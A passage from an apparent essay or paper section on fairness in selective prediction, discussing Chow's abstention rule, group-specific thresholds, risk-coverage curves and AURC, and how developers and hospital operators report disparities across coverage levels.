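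Chow's rule leads to a similar result for abstention. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.3. The new model should then answer when its confidence is at least 0.7, which gives an average loss per person of 0.14 in A and 0.20 in B. Raising B's coverage to 80% to match A's would increase B's average loss to 0.23. But if reviews take longer for people in B, and an abstention there has a loss of 0.45, the best policy is to answer everyone in B. This gives an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.275 if the threshold stays at 0.7. The right threshold therefore depends on how abstention affects the people in each group, which risk-coverage curves don't show.

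The area under a risk-coverage curve remains useful before anyone has chosen a threshold. A developer may supply the same model to a hospital that can review half its cases and another that can review a tenth. The developer can't report the gap at a single deployed threshold because the hospitals will use different ones, and some will change theirs as staffing changes. Bu and colleagues therefore aim to reduce disparities over the whole range of coverage. Reporting the area over a range fixed in advance also prevents a developer from reporting only the threshold with the smallest gap.

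*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* criticises group error rates but accepts the area under the ROC curve as a reasonable but imperfect measure of overall predictive performance, because that area adjusts for how common the outcome is in each group. This reason applies better to measures of ranking quality than to AURC, which rises with a group's error rate. A developer can use the groups' AURCs to decide which models to examine more closely. Each operator then needs to measure every group's selective risk and coverage on cases like its own, at the threshold it plans to use.
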